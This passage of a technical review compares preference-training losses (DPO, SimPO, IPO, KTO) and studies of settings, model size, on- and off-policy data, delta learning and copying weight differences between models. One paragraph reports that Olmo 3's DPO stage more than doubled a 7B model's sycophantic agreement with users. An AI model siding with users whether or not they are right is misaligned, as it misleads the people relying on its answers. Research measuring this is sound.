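$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Dropping the reference model saves some memory and time. Meng and colleagues also dropped it because DPO measures improvement over the reference model, whereas the finished model generates text according to its own probabilities. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's log ratios ranked correctly, the DPO model still gave the preferred answer a lower average log probability than the rejected one.

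Averaging over tokens is essential to SimPO. Without it, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Mistral 7B model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. SimPO's loss has no explicit or implicit KL penalty, so it does not train the model toward the reweighted reference distribution that RLHF and DPO share as a target. Instead, SimPO relies mostly on varied data and a small learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights) to keep the model from drifting.

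β has a different scale in SimPO because it multiplies a per-token average, where DPO multiplies a total over the whole answer. Meng and colleagues recommend values from 2 to 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5. This matters for Li's results.

### Li's comparison of losses

Li trained the Qwen 2.5 chat models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B in about 240 runs, using the same code, data and optimizer for every loss. The training data were pairs of the model's own solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The main measure was the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that the trained model solved. In the table, "strict" marking accepts an answer only in the required format, while "flexible" marking extracts the number from the model's response, whatever its format.

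| Training | 0.5B strict | 1.5B strict | 3B strict | 7B strict | 3B flexible | 7B flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | 62.9 | – |
| Supervised | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | – | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | – | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 40.6 | 81.0 |

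Under strict scoring, SimPO is the worst preference loss at 1.5B parameters, by more than 10 points, and the best at 7B. Li calls this a complete inversion and attributes it to model size.

The reversal disappears under flexible marking, where SimPO ranks last of the four preference losses at 7B, as it does at 1.5B. But flexible marking is not clearly the better measure. SimPO scores 4.9 points higher under strict marking, which can only happen if some answers have the right number in the required place and the flexible rule picked a different one, perhaps because the model kept writing. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. SimPO's lead over DPO under strict marking is also only 2 points, or 26 problems, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. These results don't show which of the two is better at 7B.

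The 3B results are even harder to interpret. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% under flexible marking but only 10.7% under strict marking, far below the 1.5B model's strict score, because it rarely put its answer in the required format. Supervised training raised the strict score but lowered the flexible one by almost 19 points, and DPO had much the same effect. Judged by the strict score alone, both methods would appear to have improved the model's mathematics.

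One reversal in the ranking of methods between model sizes holds under both strict and flexible marking. Supervised training on correct solutions beats every preference loss at 1.5B but falls behind DPO at 7B, by 7.4 points under strict marking and 4.7 under flexible marking. However, Li trained the 7B models with an adapter (LoRA) and trained all of the weights in the main comparison at smaller sizes. To check whether the adapter mattered, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found little difference, but this is weak evidence because formatting failures dominate the 3B scores.

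The settings are a more serious problem. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method at every size, and β = 0.1 for all four preference losses. For SimPO, this β is at most a twentieth of what its developers advise. With γ = 0.5, the preferred answer reaches the margin only when its average log probability per token is 0.5/0.1 = 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes its typical token 148 times as likely. At β = 2, a ratio of 1.28 is enough. Such a small β also makes the loss give almost equal weight to every pair, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing DPO's weighting of pairs could make a model degenerate, and something similar may have happened here. The learning rate was probably too low for KTO, since Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the optimizer that Li used.

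Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5B, five times each. None was significantly better than the original, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The best variant, ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in one loss, averaged 53.9%. Its p-value was 0.013, but the threshold for significance with 19 comparisons was 0.0026. The test could easily have missed a useful improvement, because DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and a variant whose scores varied as much would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant. The result is therefore good evidence that a new loss doesn't bring large gains at this size, but only weak evidence that all the losses are equivalent.

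A bug in Li's code makes these results somewhat less certain. For a time, the code ignored the random seed when it shuffled the training data, so supposedly independent runs were identical. After Li fixed the bug and retrained the 1.5B models, SimPO's score dropped from 43.4% to 38.7%, and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. Li also reran some of the 3B models but none of the 7B models, so each 7B score effectively comes from a single run.

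Outside GSM8K, the choice of loss made almost no difference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, five of the 1.5B models were within 0.54 points of each other. On three general reasoning tests, the range was 0.47 points at 1.5B and 0.71 at 7B. Neither these tests nor the training involved a person's preference between two answers.

Studies of chat quality suggest that SimPO works well at around 7B when tuned. Meng and colleagues tuned every loss separately in their main comparisons on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On the 7B Qwen 2.5 chat model, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports MT-Bench grades of 9.0 for both DPO and SimPO, 8.9 for KTO and 8.8 for IPO. MT-Bench is not sensitive enough to rank methods this close together. Neither comparison includes a small model,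 so they can't confirm or refute a reversal.

### Mahadik and colleagues' comparison of settings

Mahadik and colleagues used nearly 12,000 GPU-hours, about 50 times as many as Li. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on 1.9 million example conversations each, then ran DPO on 258,622 preference pairs from the public Dolci collection. They tried the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 millionths) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04) on every model, plus further combinations that varied by size. They scored each result on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers.

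The choice of settings mattered more than DPO itself. At 4B, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, more than the gain from DPO, and the worst settings left the model with a lower score than it started with.

Learning rate and β have to be tuned together. If $g = h_w - h_l$, the gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\nabla g$, so β affects both the size of each update and how soon the updates shrink as $g$ grows. Under plain gradient descent, halving β and doubling the learning rate leaves the first update unchanged. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds that adjusting the learning rate can offset much of the difference in speed that β causes. The effect is weaker with AdamW, the optimizer in both Li's and Mahadik's studies, because AdamW rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients.

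The table gives the main results by model size. Correlations are rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings of the settings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Regret is 0 for the best available setting and 1 for the worst.

| Model | Best learning rate for chat (millionths) | Best learning rate for fixed-answer tests (millionths) | Correlation between two judges | Regret when Dolci's best setting is used on UltraFeedback | Correlation between rankings at 30% and 100% of training |
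| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 8 | 4 | −0.27 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For chat quality, the best learning rate drops by a factor of ten between 1.7B and 4B. The rankings of the nine shared settings also change between these sizes. They correlate positively between 0.6B and 1.7B (0.70) and among the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82), but all six correlations between a small and a larger model are negative (−0.72 to −0.13). With nine settings, a single correlation must be about 0.7 to be clearly more than chance, so the consistent sign is stronger evidence than any one correlation.

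Of the nine shared settings, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 gave both small models their best combined score on the eleven benchmarks. The same setting was almost the worst at 4B, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret at 8B was only 0.29. Results for the three larger models also agree much less on this combined score, with a correlation of −0.02 between 8B and 14B. A developer therefore can't assume that settings from the nearest model size are the safest to copy.

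DPO's validation loss (its loss on held-out pairs) is a poor guide for choosing settings, although computing it requires no judge. Mahadik and colleagues found that picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and at 0.6B that setting was the worst of all. One reason is that the loss depends on β. For the same model and a pair with a gap of 5, the loss is 0.67 at β = 0.01 and 0.60 at β = 0.04. Comparing only settings with equal β did not solve the problem, as the correlation between the loss and the combined benchmark score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on the model.

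The best settings also depend on the benchmark. Rankings of the settings were fairly consistent across the four chat benchmarks, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. Across the seven fixed-answer tests, the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27, which is unsurprising because the tests measure such different abilities. A learning rate chosen for chat may therefore be a poor one for arithmetic.

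The two judges, an 80B Qwen model and Gemma 4 31B, agreed closely on average scores across the four chat benchmarks for models of 1.7B and larger. Agreement on individual benchmarks was sometimes much lower, such as 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14B. At 0.6B, the judges disagreed even on the averages, possibly because the model's answers differed too little between settings. The 0.6B model's chat ranking therefore depends on the judge, and the evidence for a reversal on chat comes mainly from the 1.7B model.

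Changing the preference data had as large an effect as changing the model. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned models. At 8B and 14B, the best setting for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. On UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate in the grid worked best at every size, and the highest β worked best at every size but the smallest. Training length may explain some of this. The UltraFeedback runs had 469 steps and the Dolci runs 2,031, so a higher learning rate may have compensated for fewer steps. The experiment can't separate the effect of training length from that of the data's content.

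Mahadik and colleagues also tested three Llama models. The rankings of settings correlated positively between the smallest Llama and Qwen3 models (0.67), but negatively between Llama 3B and Qwen3 4B (−0.67) and between the two 8B models (−0.40). On chat benchmarks, Llama's best learning rate fell with size, from 4×10⁻⁶ at 1B to 2×10⁻⁶ at 3B and 1×10⁻⁶ at 8B, as it broadly did for Qwen3. On all benchmarks combined, Llama's best learning rate rose with size. Three models from two Llama releases are too few to establish a trend, and at 8B, AlpacaEval's ranking of the settings correlated weakly and negatively with the rankings from the other three chat benchmarks (−0.17 to −0.42).

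Each setting also had only one training run, so some differences between neighbouring settings may be luck. Many of the best values were at the edge of the grid. For example, the lowest value in the main experiments, β = 0.01, gave the best combined score for Dolci at every Qwen3 size. The highest value was 0.08, below the 0.1 that Li used and that AWS suggests as a starting point. Preliminary searches allowed β to go up to 1, but they minimised validation loss, which is a poor guide to chat quality.

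### Why a short run can guide better than a smaller model

Mahadik's results suggest another explanation for Li's. If the best settings change with size, a loss can rise or fall in a ranking because the fixed settings suit it at one size but not at another. Together, the two studies support the fairly narrow conclusion that a method that wins at one size, with one group of settings, may not win at another size. They don't show that any particular loss becomes better as models grow, or provide a formula for converting settings between sizes.

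Mahadik and colleagues found that it works better to start training a large model with several settings and compare the early results than to copy the best setting from a smaller model. At 4B, the ranking of settings after 600 of 2,031 steps, about 30% of the run, had a correlation of 0.85 with the final ranking, and the leading setting was also the best at the end. Copying the best setting from 1.7B would have given nearly the worst result.

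A short run uses the same model, starting point and data as the full run. It covers only the first 30% of the steps, but those steps account for about 46% of the learning rate summed over the full run, because the rate in these runs climbed for the first 10% of the steps and then declined steadily to zero. A setting that moves the model too far has probably done much of its damage by then. A smaller model completes the whole run, but it may respond quite differently to the same learning rate.

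Full runs on a small model and shortened runs on a larger one can also take similar amounts of compute. Based on Mahadik and colleagues' average GPU-hours per run, nine full runs at 1.7B take about 284 GPU-hours, and nine runs at 8B that stop at 30% take about the same. These figures exclude the compute needed to score the models.

Early rankings are better for discarding weak settings than for picking a winner. At 14B, the correlation between the early and final rankings was only 0.63. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the chat ranking at 1.7B rose from 0.08 after about 20% of training to 0.72 after 30%. Among the Llama models, the leader after 20% of training finished first at 3B and 8B but not at 1B.

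### Evidence from models above 14B

There is less evidence from larger models, and it is mixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B and on the first Llama models at 7B, 13B and 30B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. On Llama without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO was better at all three sizes, and the difference was significant at 7B and 30B. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods were about equal. So this ranking did not reverse with size. However, both methods used DPO's usual learning rate, and KTO normally works best at 2 to 10 times that rate.

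The same experiments show more clearly that results from small models can fail to hold for larger ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a very simple form of PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model except the 30B, where it was significantly worse. A developer who had tested only up to 13B would have considered the two methods equally good.

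*Tulu 3* (2024), a public recipe for training chat models, compared DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that averages over tokens as SimPO does. Only the length-averaged DPO improved on the starting model overall, and it was used for both the 8B and 70B models. The paper did not report repeating the comparison at 70B, so its results show that this loss was usable at both sizes, but not whether it was the best at both.

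*Tulu 3* lowered the learning rate for its 70B model, following common practice in supervised fine-tuning, and tested several values at that size. This fits the downward trend in Mahadik's chat results. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a higher learning rate for larger models when using KTO, so whether to raise or lower the rate may depend on the loss.

Testing at full size takes a lot of computation. The final 70B run in *Tulu 3* took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, about 15 times the computation of the 8B run. Stopping a weak candidate 30% of the way through such a run would save roughly 850 GPU-hours, but the early rankings in Mahadik's study were least reliable for its largest model, which was only a fifth the size of the 70B model.

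## Whether preference data and losses carry over between model families

Mahadik and colleagues ranked DPO settings for Llama and Qwen3, and the rankings often conflicted, even for models of the same size. A developer who moves to a new family can easily change the settings but would like to keep the preference pairs, which cost more to produce. In most public datasets, however, the answers were written by models other than the one being trained.

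### Learning from answers the model would not write

Suppose that a student (the model in training) gives each token of its own answers an average probability of 0.7, and each token of another family's answers 0.5. At 200 tokens, an answer of its own is $(0.7/0.5)^{200}$, or about $10^{29}$, times more likely than one from the other family. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss on a pair is almost zero once the gap between the two answers' log ratios reaches 50. Even if that whole gap came from raising the preferred answer's probability, the student would still be about 30 million times less likely to write it than an answer of its own.

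So the student will almost never produce the preferred answer, before or after training. Training on it helps only indirectly, because the same weight updates also change the answers the student does write. How well this works has to be tested.

DPO can also favor answers that are missing from the preference data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The data contain only a preference for the first over the second, and the reference model never gives the third. A model that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 still minimizes the DPO loss, because the loss doesn't include the third answer. PPO would not produce this model, because its KL penalty rules out answers that the reference model never gives. Sampling from the faulty model would also expose the problem, since about nine in ten samples would be the third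 answer.

In on-policy data, the alternative to off-policy data, the answers come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online methods are expensive because they need a judge throughout training. A cheaper option is to generate one batch of answers before training and mix it with off-policy data, as Tulu 3's developers did. One model's on-policy data are off-policy for every other model, so a developer can reuse either procedure for a new model family but has to generate the data again.

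### Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two on five models. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and used either its existing answers or new ones from the student. The same small reward model, PairRM, labelled both sets, so the labelling standard did not change. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Its last column is the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the student's answers to UltraFeedback's. (The paper's formula for this share has the two counts swapped, but only this reading fits its algorithm and results.)

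| Student | Starting win rate | Gain from off-policy data | Gain from on-policy data | Share won by the student's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 0.62 |
| Zephyr 7B (supervised only) | 8.1 | 12.7 | 5.6 | 0.40 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.22 |

Compared with off-policy data, on-policy data helped Llama three times as much but Zephyr less than half as much. The differences for the other three models are close to sampling error, which is roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points at such low win rates. But Sun and colleagues also ran a second round of training from each first-round model, and off-policy data did better in all nine comparisons on these three models.

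Sun and colleagues attribute the split to how much alignment a model has already had. A model that rarely writes good answers learns little from comparing two of its own, so it needs varied examples from other sources. A model that already writes good answers benefits more from refining them. After Zephyr's first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the same data added only 3.0 points, while on-policy data added 12.5. This supports their explanation and means the split can't be a fixed property of Zephyr's family.

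The order of training also mattered. Zephyr's win rate reached 33.3% with UltraFeedback first and its own answers second, but only 22.2% in the reverse order. With SLiC-HF, an older pairwise loss, however, the first order cut Llama's win rate to 12.7%, about half its starting value.

To separate the effects of authorship and quality, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. These answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Used in the first round of training, they added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own answers. Used after a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers, although the two were level on raw win rate. A model's own text may have some advantage over a stronger model's, but in the first round variety mattered more than authorship or quality.

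A developer can measure the share in the last column before training, using only a few sampled answers and a reward model. The share correctly predicted the better data for every starting model in the table, but it failed when Zephyr had first trained on its own answers. Although the share was then 0.58, which favours on-policy data, UltraFeedback added 8.5 points and Zephyr's new answers added only 5.5.

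*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) instead proposes that on-policy data help mostly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. That is hard to reconcile with Llama's 6-point difference on AlpacaEval, which consists largely of open-ended requests. Both explanations may be partly right.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that losses without a reference model were unstable on off-policy data and often made the model worse. SimPO is one such loss, so good results with it on a model's own answers are weak evidence that it will work on a downloaded dataset.

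### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that answers from a weak model in another family can work very well as training data when used in pairs, although the results above suggest they would be poor. They hypothesize that the student learns from the difference in quality between the two answers (the delta), so neither answer has to be as good as the student's own.

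The simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings a model writes. Llama 3.2 3B writes 5.9 per answer on average. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model learned from the pairs to write more headings, but they contained no indication of when to stop.

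The main experiment used Tulu 3's 271,000 preference prompts to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that had received only supervised training. Tulu 3's developers had collected answers from models as large as 72B and used GPT-4o to score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead generated both answers with small models from one family and always labelled the larger model's answer as better.

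| Preference data | Average on 11 tests | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tulu 3's original data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The two Qwen models in the best pair themselves average only 57.5 and 45.8. AlpacaEval accounts for about a third of the gain, but without it the average still rises by 4.4 points, the same as with Tulu 3's data. The Qwen pair also raised the average of OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a student from a third family, from 50.0 to 55.0. OLMo 2's own preference data raised it to 54.8.

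Imitating weak answers can make a model worse. Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Supervised training on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a model θ labels a point $x$ as positive when $\theta \cdot x \geq 0$. The student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. With normally distributed points, the average update is proportional to

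$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between each model and the correct one. The update's component in the correct direction is then proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however bad both are. With a suitable amount of training, the student improves if

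$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s,$$

where $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's own errors. For example, teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 are right 60% and 53% of the time. They can improve a student with a cosine of 0.6, which is right 70% of the time, as long as $s$ is below about 0.21. If the errors are unrelated, $s$ is typically about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. However, language models learn from much the same web text, so their errors may well be related.

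Training on preference pairs can harm a student model even when the preferred answer is the better one. Geng and colleagues trained a student on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. Gains grew with the difference in quality between the paired answers until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to the 32B or 14B model's left it worse than before. The probabilities of both answers fell during these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning text better than its own.

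The developers of the open Olmo 3 models adopted delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolci Think DPO, a dataset for reasoning models that pairs answers no longer useful for imitation with even worse ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data for Olmo 3's DPO stage consists of 125,000 delta pairs, which rank an answer from Qwen3-32B above one from Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT, and 10,000 longer conversations. It also reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users whether or not they are right, more than doubled during this stage and stayed high through later training. Training on the delta pairs alone gave a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

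### Biases from using a single pair of generators

Whatever consistently distinguishes the larger model's answers from the smaller one's becomes part of the lesson, useful or not. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how serious this is. If the preferred model's answers have some feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model's with probability $p_r$, then a guess based on that feature alone picks out the preferred answer with accuracy

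$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. Adding more prompts does not help, because every new pair has the same bias. With many generators, the model that uses more bullet points is not always the preferred one, so bullet points are less informative.

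Curci and colleagues tested this with a dataset whose prompts its developers had chosen for OLMo 2 1B. Many models wrote the original answers, and a language model judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers, first with ones from a single pair of models, then from four other pairs, and finally from nine models ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge. The table shows changes in the average score on seven tests, in points.

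| Student | Original data | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B | Average of five pairs | Nine generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.18 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.83 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 2.64 | −1.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | −0.71 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Aya 23 8B | 1.77 | 0.76 | – | – |

The original data improved all six students, although their gains differed by a factor of seven. This is fairly good evidence that varied, judged preference data carry over between families. The single-pair data did worse for every student. During training, students told preferred from rejected answers about 27% more accurately on the single-pair data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match.

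Length was an obvious shortcut, since Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias and still did poorly. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, a simple classifier using only formatting distinguished the two models' answers to mathematics problems with a score of 83% (50% is chance). For another pair, it scored 100%.

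Some of the gap may come from the settings. Curci and colleagues found that the highest learning rate in their initial search often damaged students trained on single-pair data. They added lower rates in later runs, but not for the Qwen3-4B column above. The original data also had a judge. The nine-generator data are therefore the fairer test of variety, and they show modest gains over the average pair, except for Mistral, where there are none.

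Differences in how the students had been trained probably explain part of the conflict with Geng and colleagues. Their large gains were on models with only supervised training, and they gained just 0.6 and 1.2 points on finished Llama chat models. Most of Curci and colleagues' students were also finished chat models. But training can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 1B had only supervised training, and it gained 4.80 points from the original data on four tests but lost 0.14 on average with single pairs. It is also much smaller than Geng and colleagues' 7B and 8B students, so delta learning may need a more capable student.

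### Other architectures

All of these students are standard transformers, which can access every earlier token when they predict the next one. State-space models such as Mamba-2 instead compress the earlier text into a fixed-size running summary. The DPO loss applies to both without changes.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (August 2026) includes Mamba-2 alongside three transformers. It proposes a replacement loss that stops β from scaling DPO's updates. With $g = h_w - h_l$ as before, the loss is

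$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta g}}{2}.$$

This is the DPO loss minus log 2, divided by β, so the optimum is unchanged. But the gradient is now $-\sigma(-\beta g)\,\nabla g$, without the extra factor of β. At the start of training, when $g = 0$, β no longer affects the size of the update.

With ordinary DPO and plain gradient descent, a smaller β does not always move the model further from the reference. If training effectively stops once the gradient with respect to $g$ falls below some level τ, it stops at

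$$g^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big).$$

The model does not change when β is below 2τ, and it changes most when β is about 4.6τ. Qwen3-4B followed this pattern on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, where its KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 1.00 at β = 0.0025 and 0.01 at β = 0.3.

The loss also does not always show how far training has moved a model. The next table compares pairs of ordinary DPO runs that differ in β but have the same product of β and learning rate.

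| Model | Dataset | β | Largest difference in validation loss after the first pass | Ratio of KL divergences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.005 | 2.9–4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | HelpSteer3 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.003 | about 10 |
| Ministral-3B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.008 | 6.2–8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HH-RLHF | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.030 | 1.8–3.1 |

In the first row, the two losses are almost identical, but the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 48.6% and 62.4%. The replacement loss gave 49.4% and 63.4% at matching learning rates, so it does not produce better models. But it lets a developer change β without also changing the speed of training, which should make settings easier to adapt to a new model family.

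For Mamba-2, the study has only training curves on HH-RLHF, which show the same stalling at very small β. With AdamW, the β at which updates shrink by half at the start of training was about 17 times higher for Mamba-2 than for Qwen3-4B. The two models were trained on different datasets and with adapters on different layers, so the architecture may not be the cause. Both thresholds are around 10⁻⁵ or lower, far below the values people normally use. The study did not test Mamba-2's answers, so it is still unknown whether Mamba-2 gains as much from DPO as a transformer does.

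*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is a more practical test because it reused Olmo 3's post-training data on a 7B model with a different architecture, which has three recurrent layers, each keeping a running summary, for every attention layer. The model kept its advantage on knowledge tests but lagged on extended reasoning, and the developers expect that the data will need adapting. Post-training covers more than preference alignment, so the DPO stage may not be responsible for the weaker reasoning results.

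Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, are a larger gap in the evidence because many of the biggest open models are of this type. Sun, Geng, Curci, Mahadik and their colleagues all trained dense models, which use all their weights for every token. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne and Polak, 2025) extends DPO to train several experts with different preferences, but it does not test whether an ordinary recipe carries over to an existing mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, an update can send a token to a different expert, which could make the log ratios noisier.

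### Why a family can look responsive or resistant

Each model family has its own chat template, a set of special markers that show where turns begin and end. Preference datasets usually contain plain text, and the training code adds the template. If it adds the wrong one, the student learns from a prompt format it will not see in use, and most of the gain may disappear. If the code leaves out the marker that ends an answer, the student may not learn when to stop. Researchers can mistake the effects of either error for a property of the model family.

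Tokenizer differences cause less trouble when reusing preference data than in methods that combine two models' token probabilities, because each student splits the text into its own tokens. But they still affect losses that divide by the number of tokens. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalized DPO loss with β set to 5 or 10. This is equivalent to a β of 0.01 or 0.02 in ordinary DPO when both answers have 500 tokens, and 0.1 or 0.2 when both have 50. A tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens from the same text lowers the equivalent β by a sixth.

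A model that starts with short answers can improve easily by writing longer ones. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters before training and 1,903 after a round on UltraFeedback, by far the largest increase among Sun and colleagues' first-round results. Llama's answers already averaged 1,924 characters before training. Length control removes some of this advantage, but probably not all of it. On-policy data can also lengthen answers, which *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* attributes to the reward models that select the preference pairs favouring longer answers.

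Downloadable models have had very different amounts of earlier alignment, which makes comparisons between families especially misleading. A finished chat model may gain little from a public dataset because its developer has already trained it on something similar or better. Comparing Llama Instruct with a supervised-only Zephyr, which is built on Mistral, is therefore weak evidence of how the Llama and Mistral families differ. A fairer comparison would start from both base models and give them the same supervised training.

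Each model family needs its own search for training settings. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Tulu 3's recipe for Llama 3.1, in both supervised training and DPO. A developer who used the Llama settings unchanged might have concluded that OLMo 2 does not respond well to preference data.

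## Copying alignment from one open model to another

A developer who has aligned one open model can try to copy the resulting change to another instead of repeating the training. The change can be a difference in weights or a direction in the model's internal activations.

### Adding a weight difference

The simplest method subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's and adds the result to a different base model:

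$$\theta'_{\text{aligned}} = \theta'_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This method needs no data or training, but the models must have the same number of layers and the same widths because it adds the weights one by one.

Matching shapes are not enough. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and combines the two results with weights $u$:

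$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u = (1, -1), \quad uWx = 2x_1 - 3x_2$$

Suppose alignment training adds 1 to the top-left entry, so the output becomes $3x_1 - 3x_2$. A second model computes the same original function with its two internal units in the opposite order:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u' = (-1, 1), \quad u'W'x = 2x_1 - 3x_2$$

Adding 1 to the top-left entry of this matrix gives $x_1 - 3x_2$, which lowers the first coefficient from 2 to 1 instead of raising it to 3. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to have their units in the same order. A model that continues training from another's weights mostly keeps the order, so shared ancestry matters when copying a weight change between models.

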